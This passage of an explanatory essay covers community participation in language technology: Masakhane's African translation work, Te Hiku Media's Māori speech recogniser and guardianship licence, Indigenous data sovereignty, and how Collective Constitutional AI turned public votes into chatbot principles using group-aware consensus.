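In COACT's second stage, fieldwork, researchers hold interviews and group discussions and take the findings back to the community. Speakers and other interested parties then decide together whether to build anything and, if so, what. They can vote or aim for consensus. They also agree on a timetable, who will pay for upkeep, and who will own the data. Developers contribute by explaining what each option, including doing nothing, could do and what it would cost.

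This stage typically fails because the project depends on the community agreeing to it. If a grant pays two engineers to deliver an app within 18 months, the team will treat objections as reasons to change the app rather than to abandon it. One remedy is to fund the fieldwork separately, so that everyone gets paid for it whatever the community decides. Bird suggests starting with a small pilot devoted to building relationships, and writing proposals that leave room for later decisions. Caselli and colleagues add that consent means little if researchers use terms people don't know, and that a community may stop a project after it has begun.

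A community can have good reasons to refuse a language tool. At an Australian government meeting on digital support for Indigenous languages, Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man, argued that people revive a language by reconnecting with each other and with their country, not through an app. A community that shares his view might spend the money on a teacher instead. Others might fear that a hospital with a translation app would stop hiring interpreters.

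But a collective refusal also affects people who would have benefited, such as a deaf member who wants captions or an emigrant's daughter who wants to learn the language. It also may not stop others from building a tool, since a company can still train a model on text that is already online. In practice, the community can withhold little more than its own help and unpublished recordings.

Waiting usually leaves a community more options than building a tool, since it can still agree later but can't easily recall data it has released. However, delay may be just as irreversible when a language's last fluent speakers are old. In that case, the community could record them now, keep the recordings to itself and decide about software later. Researchers often present recording and building as a single project, so speakers may not realise that they can have one without the other.

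### Masakhane

Masakhane is an example of participation in the development stage. According to *Masakhane* (2020), the network began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning event, to build machine translation for African languages and a community of researchers to work on it. The paper's first listed author is ∀, the mathematical symbol for "for all", which represents the whole community. African researchers had been nearly absent from the field. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) cites a count in which only five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations at the field's five major conferences in 2018 were African.

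Masakhane set no entry requirements, and within a year over 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined. Nekoto and colleagues list the roles that machine translation needs: people who write in the language, translators, curators who select the data, technologists who train models, evaluators who judge the output, and "stakeholders", the people the technology affects. Participants could move between roles. For example, someone who joined to get school materials in their own language could learn to train a model and then advise writers on what text it needed. Experienced researchers from Africa and abroad acted as mentors and supplied a tutorial that let beginners train a translation model on a free online service. Participants voted on the agendas for weekly video meetings, and open notes let people follow the ones they missed.

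The network published 46 benchmarks, each consisting of a trained model and a test score for later researchers to beat. Most of the models translated from English, into 39 African languages in all. The 33 contributors chose the language pairs they cared about. Participants also created new data. Some Nigerians translated their own writing, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian held sessions where Damara speakers collected and translated phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped obtain its translated records, which were public but hard to access.

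Most of the models were trained on religious texts translated for missionary work, so the automatic test, which used the same kind of text, might overstate their quality. Eleven volunteers who spoke the languages therefore corrected 707 translations of other material in ten days, often with help from family and friends. The table below compares BLEU, the automatic score, with the number of corrections per word in a survey about COVID-19. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

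| Language | Training examples | BLEU on religious text | Corrections per word, COVID-19 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 1.11 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 0.92 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 0.85 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 0.09 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 0.53 |

The Fon model had a slightly higher BLEU score than the Shona model, but in the survey its translations needed nearly one correction per word, about twice the rate for Shona. Igbo and Yoruba had almost equal amounts of training data and similar BLEU scores, but the Igbo translations needed more than nine times as many corrections. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the difference to Igbo's many dialects, which the training data mixed together, while the evaluator had to settle on one.

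These figures are rough. The survey had only 39 questions and statements, and most languages had one evaluator, who may have been strict or lenient. Two people who corrected the same Hausa translations agreed only moderately about which were worst. On a different test, made from TED talks, Yoruba translations needed 0.51 corrections per word. Still, the automatic scores did not reveal most of these problems, and finding them required people who could read the languages.

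Nekoto and colleagues judged the project by the number and variety of its participants, languages and results. By that measure it did well, since many of these languages had no published human evaluation of machine translation before. The project didn't compare its models with any that outsiders had built without speakers' involvement, so it doesn't show that participation makes translations better.

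Elsewhere, development often fails because speakers only supply data. They never hear about a bad choice of test or model, so they can't correct it.

### Who defines correct output

The Igbo evaluator had to decide which dialect was correct before correcting anything, and speech recognition involves many similar decisions. In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue that developers make language policy whenever they choose a standard spelling or treat a switch from Swahili to English as noise. Under their framework, the language community would make these decisions, defining what counts as a correct, meaningful and trustworthy result before developers turned those definitions into labels and scores.

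In Yoruba, for example, *ọkọ* means "husband", *ọkọ́* means "hoe" and *ọkọ̀* means "vehicle", and only the tone of the last syllable differs. If developers remove tone marks before scoring, a speech recogniser that confuses all three words can still get a perfect word error rate. If they keep the marks, confusing "husband" with "hoe" counts the same as misspelling a loanword. Cunningham and colleagues recommend reporting a separate tone error rate and asking speakers how serious each kind of error is.

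Speakers' judgements of how serious each error is can change which system ranks higher. Suppose two speech recognisers each transcribe 100 words. The first makes ten errors, all spellings that differ from the official one but that speakers accept. The second makes six errors, two that are accepted spellings and four that change the meaning. The second has the lower word error rate, at 6 per cent against 10. If speakers count a change of meaning as 1 and an accepted spelling as 0.1, the first has a weighted error score of 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the second has 4 + 2 × 0.1 = 4.2, so the first is much better.

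Even when a transcript is perfect, other software can misinterpret it. Cunningham and colleagues give an example from Twi, a Ghanaian language, in which a phrase about someone's mother can be praise but looks like an insult when translated literally. Software that treats Hindi *aap* and *tum* as the same word loses a distinction between polite and familiar "you", like the one between French *vous* and *tu*.

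The proposed audit starts with a description of the setting, the speakers and the risks. The organisers then assemble test phrases that include idioms, polite forms, mixed languages and requests the system should refuse. Fluent speakers of each language variety judge the results alongside a technical evaluator and, where mistakes could be dangerous, a local expert in the subject. They label three kinds of harm: misrecognition, where the system gets the words wrong; misalignment, where it gets the meaning wrong; and mistrust, where people stop using the system because it seems unreliable or intrusive. When evaluators disagree, the community's evaluators make the final decision and record their reasons, so an outside majority can't outvote them.

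Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet tested the framework, and they acknowledge that a small community may not have enough evaluators. A community's definition can also exclude some of its own members. If elders write the rules, they may mark teenagers' mixed speech as wrong, and a speech recogniser trained on those labels would work badly for teenagers. Elders could reasonably set the standard for a dictionary, but a tool that transcribes calls to a clinic has to handle the way callers actually talk.

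Speakers may also want a system not to recognise or record some of their speech. Cunningham and colleagues call this "productive non-recognition", and give cultural protocol, privacy and resistance to surveillance as reasons. A community might want a recogniser to work at the clinic but not at a ceremony, for example, or might not want the police to be able to search its phone calls by keyword. Most developers treat every unrecognised phrase as an error, so a community that wants some speech to go unrecognised has to write that into the test.

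A system that refuses to transcribe a sacred song is difficult to build because it has to recognise the song first, which means listening to it and probably learning from recordings of it. Safer methods would be to leave such material out of the training data, require users to press a button before the system listens, or ban the system from certain places. None of these prevents someone else from training a recogniser on the same language. Some community members may also want the transcription that others want to prevent. For example, a deaf woman may need captions to follow a ceremony.

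### Deployment and maintenance

During deployment, the community helps decide who gets the tool first, where people shouldn't use it and who will teach others to use it. Petti and colleagues recommend that developers first run a small pilot with a willing group and fix what goes wrong. Many projects never get this far, because researchers can publish a paper about a prototype and move on. Others release a tool in a form that doesn't suit its users. Caselli and colleagues give the example of a technical interface for reporting bugs in a place with little internet access, where a phone number or a monthly visit would probably bring in more complaints.

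Maintenance is the last stage and the easiest to neglect. Someone has to pay for servers, correct errors and add new words. The community decides who takes this on and when to retire the tool, while developers train local people and remain available for technical help. Petti and colleagues note that users may not want the responsibility, and handing them ownership can then amount to abandoning the tool. One researcher interviewed by Cooper and colleagues called apps and websites "disposable" and advised storing the data in an archival format that will outlast them. A dictionary app may stop working when phones change, but a community that has its recordings and word lists in ordinary files can commission another.

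After its first models, Masakhane produced data for recognising names in text and for speech synthesis, as well as its own language model, Markl and colleagues report. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, 2024) reports that Masakhane has also formed a partnership with Lelapa AI, an African company that sells transcription and text analysis in Afrikaans, isiZulu and Sesotho. Whitehead reports in *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa* (2026) that by September 2026 Lelapa was adding speech generation and preparing to expand outside Africa. Sales can keep a tool running after a grant ends, but a tool for Dendi, which has about 257,000 speakers, is unlikely to attract many paying customers.

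The network is also no longer alone in building tools for African languages. In July 2026 five African governments and the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, began a programme to extend Nigeria's approach to language models to other countries, described in Whitehead's *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* (2026). Two months later Tether, a cryptocurrency company, released translation models for 19 African languages that run on phones and laptops without an internet connection, according to Whitehead's *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages* (2026). Speakers of these languages may no longer need to build a translator themselves, but they still have an interest in which one their clinic uses, who has tested it and who is responsible for its mistakes.

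### Time, money and grants

Working with a community takes more time and money than downloading text. Petti and colleagues say that learning about a culture can take years, and Bird warns that researchers may spend years building relationships and then see the project shut down. Collecting good data is also expensive. AI4Bharat, a university laboratory in India, recorded speech in 22 languages for a dataset called IndicVoices. According to Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, it wrote role-play scenes for individual states and districts. When it tried them out in a rural area, it changed "hailing a cab" to arranging transport for cattle or grain. It paid people according to local daily wages and recorded some speech over ordinary telephone lines to include people without smartphones.

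Other methods cost less. An Indonesian group produced data in ten local languages by translating an existing Indonesian dataset, whose people and places were already familiar. A language model can also write a first draft for speakers to correct, which Radiya-Dixit and Bogen consider better than full automation when money is short. However, people who correct a draft tend to keep its subjects and phrasing, so the result may be grammatical but still sound like a translation from English.

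Most community projects depend on grants, which gives funders a say in their goals. In another of Caselli and colleagues' fictional cases, a doctoral student working with trade unions asks for money to make a text-analysis tool easier to interpret, and the funder agrees only if she changes her research topic. Real funders also have priorities. LINGUA Africa chose 26 projects covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages, and tied them to uses such as health, farming and justice, according to Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026). A community that most wanted an archive of songs would probably have found it harder to qualify. Masakhane used a grant from Google Cloud to train models on its larger datasets. Bird recommends helping Indigenous organisations apply for money directly, so that they receive it and can hire the researchers.

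### The objection from scale

The most serious practical objection is that a project for one language can't keep up with models that serve hundreds. There are roughly 7,000 languages, and most will never have a project like Masakhane. Large models can also apply what they learn from one language to another. Nekoto and colleagues acknowledge that training on many languages together often gives better translations than training on one pair, especially for languages with little data. A community that insisted on building everything itself might wait years for a translator that is worse than a multilingual model.

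But the companies that build such models can't easily tell how well they work. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), nearly half of them at Google, observe in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that developers are unlikely to be competent in most of the languages in their training data. They also doubt that languages are separate, countable things with agreed names and spellings, since in many places one language blends into the next. A developer can therefore list a language as supported even though the model produces text that no speaker would accept. Masakhane's misleading BLEU scores came from small models, but developers of larger models also need someone who can read the output.

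Communities can also share some of the work. Several of Cooper and colleagues' interviewees favoured designing for one community and then scaling a "digital shell", a template that other communities fill with their own content. Software, tutorials and audit forms can spread this way, but each project still has to build its own relationships, and a template made for one community may carry its assumptions to the next. Communities can also contribute to large models without building their own. For example, the company Cohere worked with HausaNLP, a group working on Hausa and other African languages, and used a dataset from one of the group's projects in its multilingual Aya model.

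Large companies could afford to build tools with hundreds of language communities. Suppose a team of four (two speakers, a linguist and an engineer) works on each language for two years, at an average cost of $40,000 per person per year. One language would cost $320,000 and 300 languages $96 million, less than a tenth of the billion dollars or more that it can cost to train one of the largest models. Finding 600 speakers with time to spare and 300 linguists whom the communities trust would be harder than funding the work, and two speakers can't represent a divided community.

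Even a company that won't pay for that could ask a few speakers of each language to test the model before release, publish their findings, and leave the language switched off if the speakers judge the output harmful. For a language with a few thousand speakers, this might take several weeks. It would fall well short of what Markl and colleagues want, because the company would still have chosen the goal, but speakers could at least object before their hospital started using the model.

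## Keeping community control of language data and tools

Speakers who help design a language tool can lose their influence over it after release. Anyone who downloads the recordings can share copies, which the original team can't recall. Many datasets have licences that permit any use, including uses the speakers would have refused, such as monitoring phone calls. Removing a speaker's contribution from a trained model is even harder, because each recording slightly changes a huge number of the model's internal values, and later recordings change the same values again. Engineers therefore can't find the contribution in a single place and delete it.

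### Data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Data sovereignty is a people's right to govern the collection, storage and use of data about them, including their language. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has spent years trying to put this into practice. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), the organisation cites Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. But the declaration isn't a binding treaty. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. A law that protects individuals offers little help here, because a model of a dialect may not identify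 anyone.

Katharina Ruckstuhl compares the treatment of Indigenous data as *datum nullius*, data that belong to no one, with *terra nullius*, the legal fiction that allowed colonisers to treat Indigenous land as free for the taking. The comparison is imperfect because copying a recording leaves the original in place, but the speakers lose control over its use, and perhaps income if somebody else sells the product. According to Smart and colleagues, some communities' ideas of ownership can cover a whole language and all its uses, not only recordings. Such a claim is hard to apply to a language that outsiders may freely learn and speak, whereas a claim over particular recordings and tools is easier to defend.

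In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. For a speech archive, collective benefit means that the speakers gain something they value, and authority to control means that they decide who may use the recordings. Responsibility means that whoever holds the archive must show how its use supports the community. Ethics means that the community's rights and wellbeing come first throughout, including in later uses that nobody planned.

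CARE complements FAIR, an older set of principles under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable. A dataset could meet all the FAIR principles without benefiting the speakers of the language it records. CARE has no means of enforcement, however, so an archive can endorse it without changing anything.

### Consent from a person and from a people

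Free, prior and informed consent means that people agree without pressure, before the work starts, and knowing what they are agreeing to. They must also be able to refuse. Under the UN Declaration, states should seek this consent from Indigenous peoples through the peoples' own representative institutions, so consent involves group decisions as well as individual ones.

*Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) describes a project at the University of Waikato. Professor Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice from 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings by one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. They asked 68 fluent speakers, including some of her relatives, to tell her real voice from the synthetic one. The listeners were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Katipa consented and was paid, but the voice speaks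 the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, which she shares with many people who were never asked. Keegan says that the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but to the collective from a Māori perspective. He hasn't released it publicly and is discussing guardianship with the three tribes she belongs to.

A project can require consent from both the speaker and the community. If the speaker must consent, nobody has to be recorded, and tribal leaders cannot agree to the use of a grandmother's stories against her wishes. The community's consent keeps one person from signing away a shared resource, since a company could otherwise obtain a convincing voice in any dialect by paying one speaker. But it also lets the group stop a member who wants to give her own voice to the world, which is a real loss for her.

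Someone interviewed on the radio in 1991 could hardly have given informed consent to the use of the recording to train a speech recogniser. Under the Māori data sovereignty principles reproduced in *Respectful Handling of Data*, the less clearly consent is defined, the stronger the governance should be. An archive might, for example, ask the speaker's family for permission and keep the recording out of any product that outsiders can download.

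### How Te Hiku built a speech recogniser

Te Hiku began broadcasting in 1990 and kept its recordings of fluent speakers. It also set up tape recorders, and later video cameras, at community meetings. When it digitised the archive, its staff found that transcribing native speakers by hand was slow, so in 2018 it obtained public funding to teach computers Māori.

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with accurate transcripts, which most of the archive lacked. Te Hiku therefore asked the public to record phrases. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that about 2,500 people contributed more than 200,000 phrases, or over 300 hours of speech, in ten days. That averages only about seven minutes per person. Te Hiku attributes this response to the trust it had built as a tribal radio station, which an outside company wouldn't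 have.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data then grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, the team changed to a newer type of model, and the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from the model. Lee reports 92 per cent accuracy for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. Te Hiku built its own test for Māori, so its scores aren't directly comparable with another developer's.

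The language specialists can hold back a release even when the error rate improves. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so that *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, though they spell it with *wh*. One new version of the recogniser scored better overall but no longer handled this pronunciation reliably. It transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. It also confused two grammatical markers, *ko* and *kua*. The specialists were willing to release it with the *ko* and *kua* errors, because either word gave a grammatical sentence, but not with the *wh* errors, because the recogniser would have worked poorly for the tribes it was meant to serve.

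The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write every *h* sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori with regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech, which fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further. An outside company that saw only the overall score would probably have released the faulty version. Te Hiku's specialists could stop its release because they worked for the organisation that made that decision.

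### The guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media has not given everyone, including large technology companies, open access to its data and tools. The main reason, according to its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, is that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from publicly available tools, so open access would mainly help those who already have money and computers. Te Hiku also objects to the terms on which companies collect data. At the time of its 2022 article, anyone who uploaded material to Google's services gave Google the right to create derivative works from it, which could include training software that Google then sold.

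*Kaitiakitanga* means roughly guardianship, and Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of its data, not the owner. It licenses its speech tools through an API, which lets another program send in a recording and receive a transcript without obtaining the model. Developers must first sign a legally binding agreement. According to Kukutai, it prohibits surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language data, mining Māori data, and any other use inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. People who send in recordings remain the guardians of those recordings and can choose whether to let Te Hiku use them to improve the service. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* sets similar terms for its transcription website and bans using the site to build other Māori language models.

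This lets Te Hiku cut off a customer who breaks the agreement, as well as take legal action. But it may not notice if a company transcribes thousands of hours of audio through the API and trains a rival system on the transcripts. The ban could also apply to people Te Hiku wants to help, such as a Māori student from another tribe who wants to build a dataset from her grandparents' recordings. She can ask for permission, but *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) warns that the team is too small to answer every request, though it puts Indigenous communities first.

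Other Māori disagree with parts of this approach. The writer Karaitiana Taiuru, in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, argues that computerised voice recognition and translation of Māori are colonisation, no matter who builds them. He also criticises Māori who create new technical terms and don't share them, because words that nobody can freely use won't become normal. Despite his objection to the technology, he elsewhere proposes five new licences for it, based on Te Hiku's.

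### Māori language technology in 2026

The licence governs Te Hiku's own data and tools, but large companies have trained models on Māori from other sources. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recogniser, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, which is 0.2 per cent of the total but more than four times what Te Hiku's ten-day campaign collected. Te Hiku responded in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes its main questions, which include who gave developers access to Indigenous data and who gave them the right to release a model derived from it.

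By 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could all write fluently in the standard form of Māori taught in schools. This is useful for speakers who want help with a letter, but it also leaves Māori communities with little language data to withhold except what companies can't find online, especially material in dialects and unpublished archives.

Keegan wants each tribe to have its own language model, trained on its own people's speech. His synthetic voice is an encouraging start, with a word error rate of 6.78 per cent, but a language model normally needs far more data than a voice. A tribe could adapt an existing open model, though it would then be building on whatever text that model's developer had scraped. Money is another constraint. Google gave the Waikato project a grant without imposing conditions or taking a share of ownership, and a Wellington company donated a year of hosting, but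 the hosting will need funding after that.

The Māori language body Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori has worked directly with Google to improve how Google Maps pronounces place names, so even drivers who would never install a Māori language app will hear the better pronunciation (Tukaki, 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*). Others want to keep their distance from technology companies. In November 2026 the technologist Amber Craig warned against handing data to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). A community can reconcile these positions by deciding case by case, since correcting the names on a map gives away much less than handing over an archive of elders' stories.

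### What each instrument can enforce

A community licence depends on copyright or contract. Whoever holds the copyright in a recording can sue someone who copies it unlawfully. But copyright doesn't cover a language's vocabulary or grammar, and some countries allow data mining without permission. EU law, for instance, permits commercial mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. A contract can forbid much more, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer breaks the agreement and posts the data online, the community can sue the customer, but may have no contractual claim against a stranger who downloads it.

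In a data trust, trustees hold rights over data and have a legal duty to manage them for a group of beneficiaries. They can negotiate one agreement for thousands of speakers, and they can hire a lawyer and take a company to court, which few speakers could afford alone. However, a trust can only enforce the rights it has, and speakers may distrust the trustees as much as the company. Trustees who keep data on someone else's servers also depend on that firm's terms. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a storage network for Māori organisations that is being set up by Te Kāhui Raraunga, a charitable trust that works on data for Māori tribal leaders.

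An access committee of speakers reviews requests one at a time. It can refuse, release only part of an archive, or let a researcher work on the community's own computers and take away only the results. It is good at judging uses that nobody foresaw when writing a licence, but the reviews take a lot of time. If five members each spend two hours per request, 40 requests a year take 400 hours, and people who wait six months for an answer may go elsewhere. Once the committee hands over a copy, it relies on the recipient's honesty or on a contract.

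A withdrawal clause can oblige a developer to delete a recording when its contributor asks, and to leave it out of the next model. Removing the recording's influence from the current model usually means retraining without it. Researchers have proposed dividing the data into slices, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, so that a deletion affects only one model. If 300 hours of recordings were divided into 20 slices, engineers would retrain on about 15 hours. But each model would also have learned from only 15 hours, so the method is poorly suited to a small language. A more practical clause would set a date by which the developer must replace the old model.

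Material is also hard to withdraw once it has been released under an open licence. The organisation Whose Knowledge? publishes its site under a Creative Commons licence, and its *Open Licenses* lets marginalised communities make later requests about material they have shared. The licence is irrevocable, so the organisation can change its own pages but can't cancel the permission of someone who already has a copy.

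Documentation can record who spoke, what they agreed to and which uses they ruled out. McMillan-Major (2023), in *Language Dataset Documentation Design*, created a toolkit that communities and researchers fill in together while they plan a dataset, when their answers can still change it. She drew on ethical guidelines and licences from deaf and Indigenous communities, and left a full study of the toolkit in use for later work. Documentation can't prevent misuse on its own, but it can serve as evidence in a dispute. People also lose documents, so a New Zealand government lab embeds Te Hiku's licence terms in images, reports and videos, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. This helps honest users follow the terms, though it doesn't stop others from removing them.

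Web scraping bypasses most of these arrangements, because the scraper's operator signs no agreement, asks no committee for permission and may never read the documentation. A website can publish a file asking scrapers to stay away, but their operators can ignore it. Requiring a login and limiting downloads protects recordings better, and keeping them offline is safer still. But Te Hiku put its archive online partly to reach the 84 per cent of its tribes' members who live outside the far north. It acknowledged in its 2022 article that hiding knowledge from outsiders can also hide it from the people who should inherit it.

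Keeping control of a tool can also make it harder to use. An API lets people use a model without giving them a copy, but it requires an internet connection. Keith's *Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for Te Reo Māori and 'Ōlelo Hawaiʻi* describes small voice models being developed to run on battery or solar power for speakers in remote places. These models work offline, but anyone who has the device may be able to copy the model on it.

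### The case for open data

Supporters of open data argue that small languages need it most. Students will choose to work on languages with datasets they can download immediately, and a company won't negotiate with a committee to reach a few thousand customers. Open data also let other researchers check a system's claimed accuracy. And because companies will build multilingual models anyway, withholding good recordings may leave speakers with worse products, trained on the little material available on the web. A New Zealand firm that worked with Microsoft on Māori translation similarly wanted to make the technology "free to everybody", according to ACS's *Microsoft taps NZ firm to improve Māori translation*.

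Communities that restrict their own data also benefit from what others share openly. Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser with Mozilla's open-source DeepSpeech, and the Waikato team used open-source software for its voice. One reply is that a grandmother's stories differ from code that volunteers chose to share. That seems right for the stories but less convincing for a list of ordinary words.

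Te Hiku's stronger reply is that giving everyone equal permission to use data doesn't benefit everyone equally. If a dataset is free to everyone, a company with thousands of processors can turn it into a product within weeks and sell it back to the speakers, while the local school still has no engineer. Open data may also attract developers, but not necessarily good ones. Te Hiku wants other communities to be able to build their own tools. Its Papa Reo platform, which received $13 million in public funding in 2019, is meant to let smaller Indigenous language communities develop speech tools while keeping control of their data, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

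Licences with different terms for different users are a compromise. A community could let its own schools and businesses use recordings for free, allow research if the results are shared with it, and charge large companies. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, written by African researchers, gives users in Africa and other developing countries broader free permissions than users elsewhere, who must agree on benefits for the community. Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Community-Driven Data Practices for Advancing Ethical and Equitable AI*, likewise see equitable licensing as a way to redistribute benefits and encourage local ownership.

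Such terms are harder to manage than a single open licence. A foreign company could set up a local subsidiary, or a student could publish a model that anyone may then copy. Many open repositories accept only data that everybody can use on the same terms, so fewer developers will find the dataset. If the fee is high, a company may scrape what it can instead.

Communities can also attract developers without giving them the data. They could publish a small sample, keep a larger test set private and offer to use it to test any model a developer submits. The developer would learn, for example, that its recogniser fails on northern *wh*, and would have to come back to the speakers for help fixing it.

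## Turning public input into rules for a chatbot

Te Hiku Media can set terms for its recordings because it holds them, but no community holds all the text that a general chatbot learns from, which is taken from across the web. The public can still influence the rules the chatbot follows, but somebody has to turn many people's opinions into a text that a developer can use in training. Researchers have tried this in two ways. In Collective Constitutional AI, people proposed principles and voted on them. In OpenAI's collective alignment project, people ranked a chatbot's answers, and the company inferred possible rules from the rankings.

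### Proposing principles and voting on them

Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the first experiment in 2023. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who had passed screening questions about AI. According to Anthropic's comparison of the resulting constitution with its own, the invitation read, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website for large online consultations. Polis shows people one short statement at a time, and they vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". They can add their own statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to each other. This makes it hard to start a quarrel, but also means that nobody has to give a reason or listen to one. Polis is therefore a tool for elicitation (drawing out and recording people's views) and involves little deliberation.

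Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.) The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything too badly phrased to understand, which left 275 statements. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

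The moderators also removed statements they considered irrelevant, which took more judgement. Two of these were that the AI should report illegal activity and that it should keep up with current events. A new constitution couldn't have given a 2023 chatbot either ability. But an AI agent that can send email could report a crime, and whether it should is now a serious question. Moderators have good reason to reject a demand that engineers can't meet, but if they delete it, nobody finds out how many people agree with it.

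### Group-aware consensus

The researchers then had to decide which of the 275 statements had enough support. They used group-aware consensus, a score that is high only if every opinion group tends to agree with a statement. With a simple vote count, a large group could have outvoted a small one on every question.

The grouping starts with a table of votes that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal components analysis finds the two patterns of voting that best separate the participants and uses them to place each person on a flat map. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups of people who lie close together, in this case two. The members of each group had voted alike, but they didn't necessarily share an ethnicity, a religion or a party. The researchers chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly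 to avoid claiming that anyone spoke for a particular population.

The score for a statement *s* is the product of the groups' agreement rates:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Each term is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. The score is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees. Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. In the following invented examples, group A has 900 members and group B has 100.

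| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall support | Score | Enters the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 94% | 0.59 | No |
| 90% | 80% | 89% | 0.72 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

Only the least popular of the three statements passes, because the small group supports it as strongly as the large one does. This protects group B from being ignored, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own cluster.

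Under the formula, a "pass" lowers a statement's score as much as a "disagree" does. If 80 per cent of each group agree with a statement and everyone else passes, it scores 0.64 and fails, although nobody objects to it. A statement succeeds with 86 per cent agreement in each group, even if the other 14 per cent strongly object. A rule about reclaimed slurs might well fail simply because most people have no opinion on it.

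The cut-off also becomes stricter when the clustering method divides people into more groups. To reach 0.723, a statement needs about 85 per cent agreement in each group if there are two groups, nearly 90 per cent if there are three, and nearly 94 per cent if there are five.

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. The last statement scored 0.723, so the cutoff for agreement came from this count, not from a judgment about how much agreement was enough. The researchers wanted texts of similar length and density because they were using Anthropic's training method unchanged and thought it more likely to work that way. This also made the two constitutions easier to compare, but it meant that the length of a company document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

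The median score was 0.70, so many statements scored close to the cutoff, and chance probably determined whether some of them passed. Each participant saw only a fraction of the 275 statements, so each statement received at most about 139 votes on average. If 70 people from each group vote on a statement that 86 per cent of each group would support, sampling error alone could put its score between about 0.64 and 0.84.

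### From 275 statements to 75 principles

Three researchers independently merged statements that repeated the same idea and settled their differences by discussion. A request for an AI that was "easily understandable" and another for clear and concise answers became one principle, and ten statements about bias, balance and facts became four. Huang and colleagues merged them because participants hadn't seen every earlier statement, and an idea shouldn't count for more just because several people submitted it. That is reasonable, but Anthropic's constitution kept its own repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless".

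The researchers then reworded each statement as a comparison, because constitutional training works on pairs of answers. "AI should be respectful" kept most of its meaning when it became "Choose the response that is most respectful", but prohibitions lost more. Participants wrote that AI should never control humans, and the model learned to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which means it still has to choose one when both are manipulative.

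The finished constitution had 75 principles. Some are specific, such as asking for clarification when a question is unclear. Others give a model little guidance, such as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile" or has "the least jealousy towards humans". Some can conflict. One favours answering questions "without filter", while another favours the most law-abiding response.

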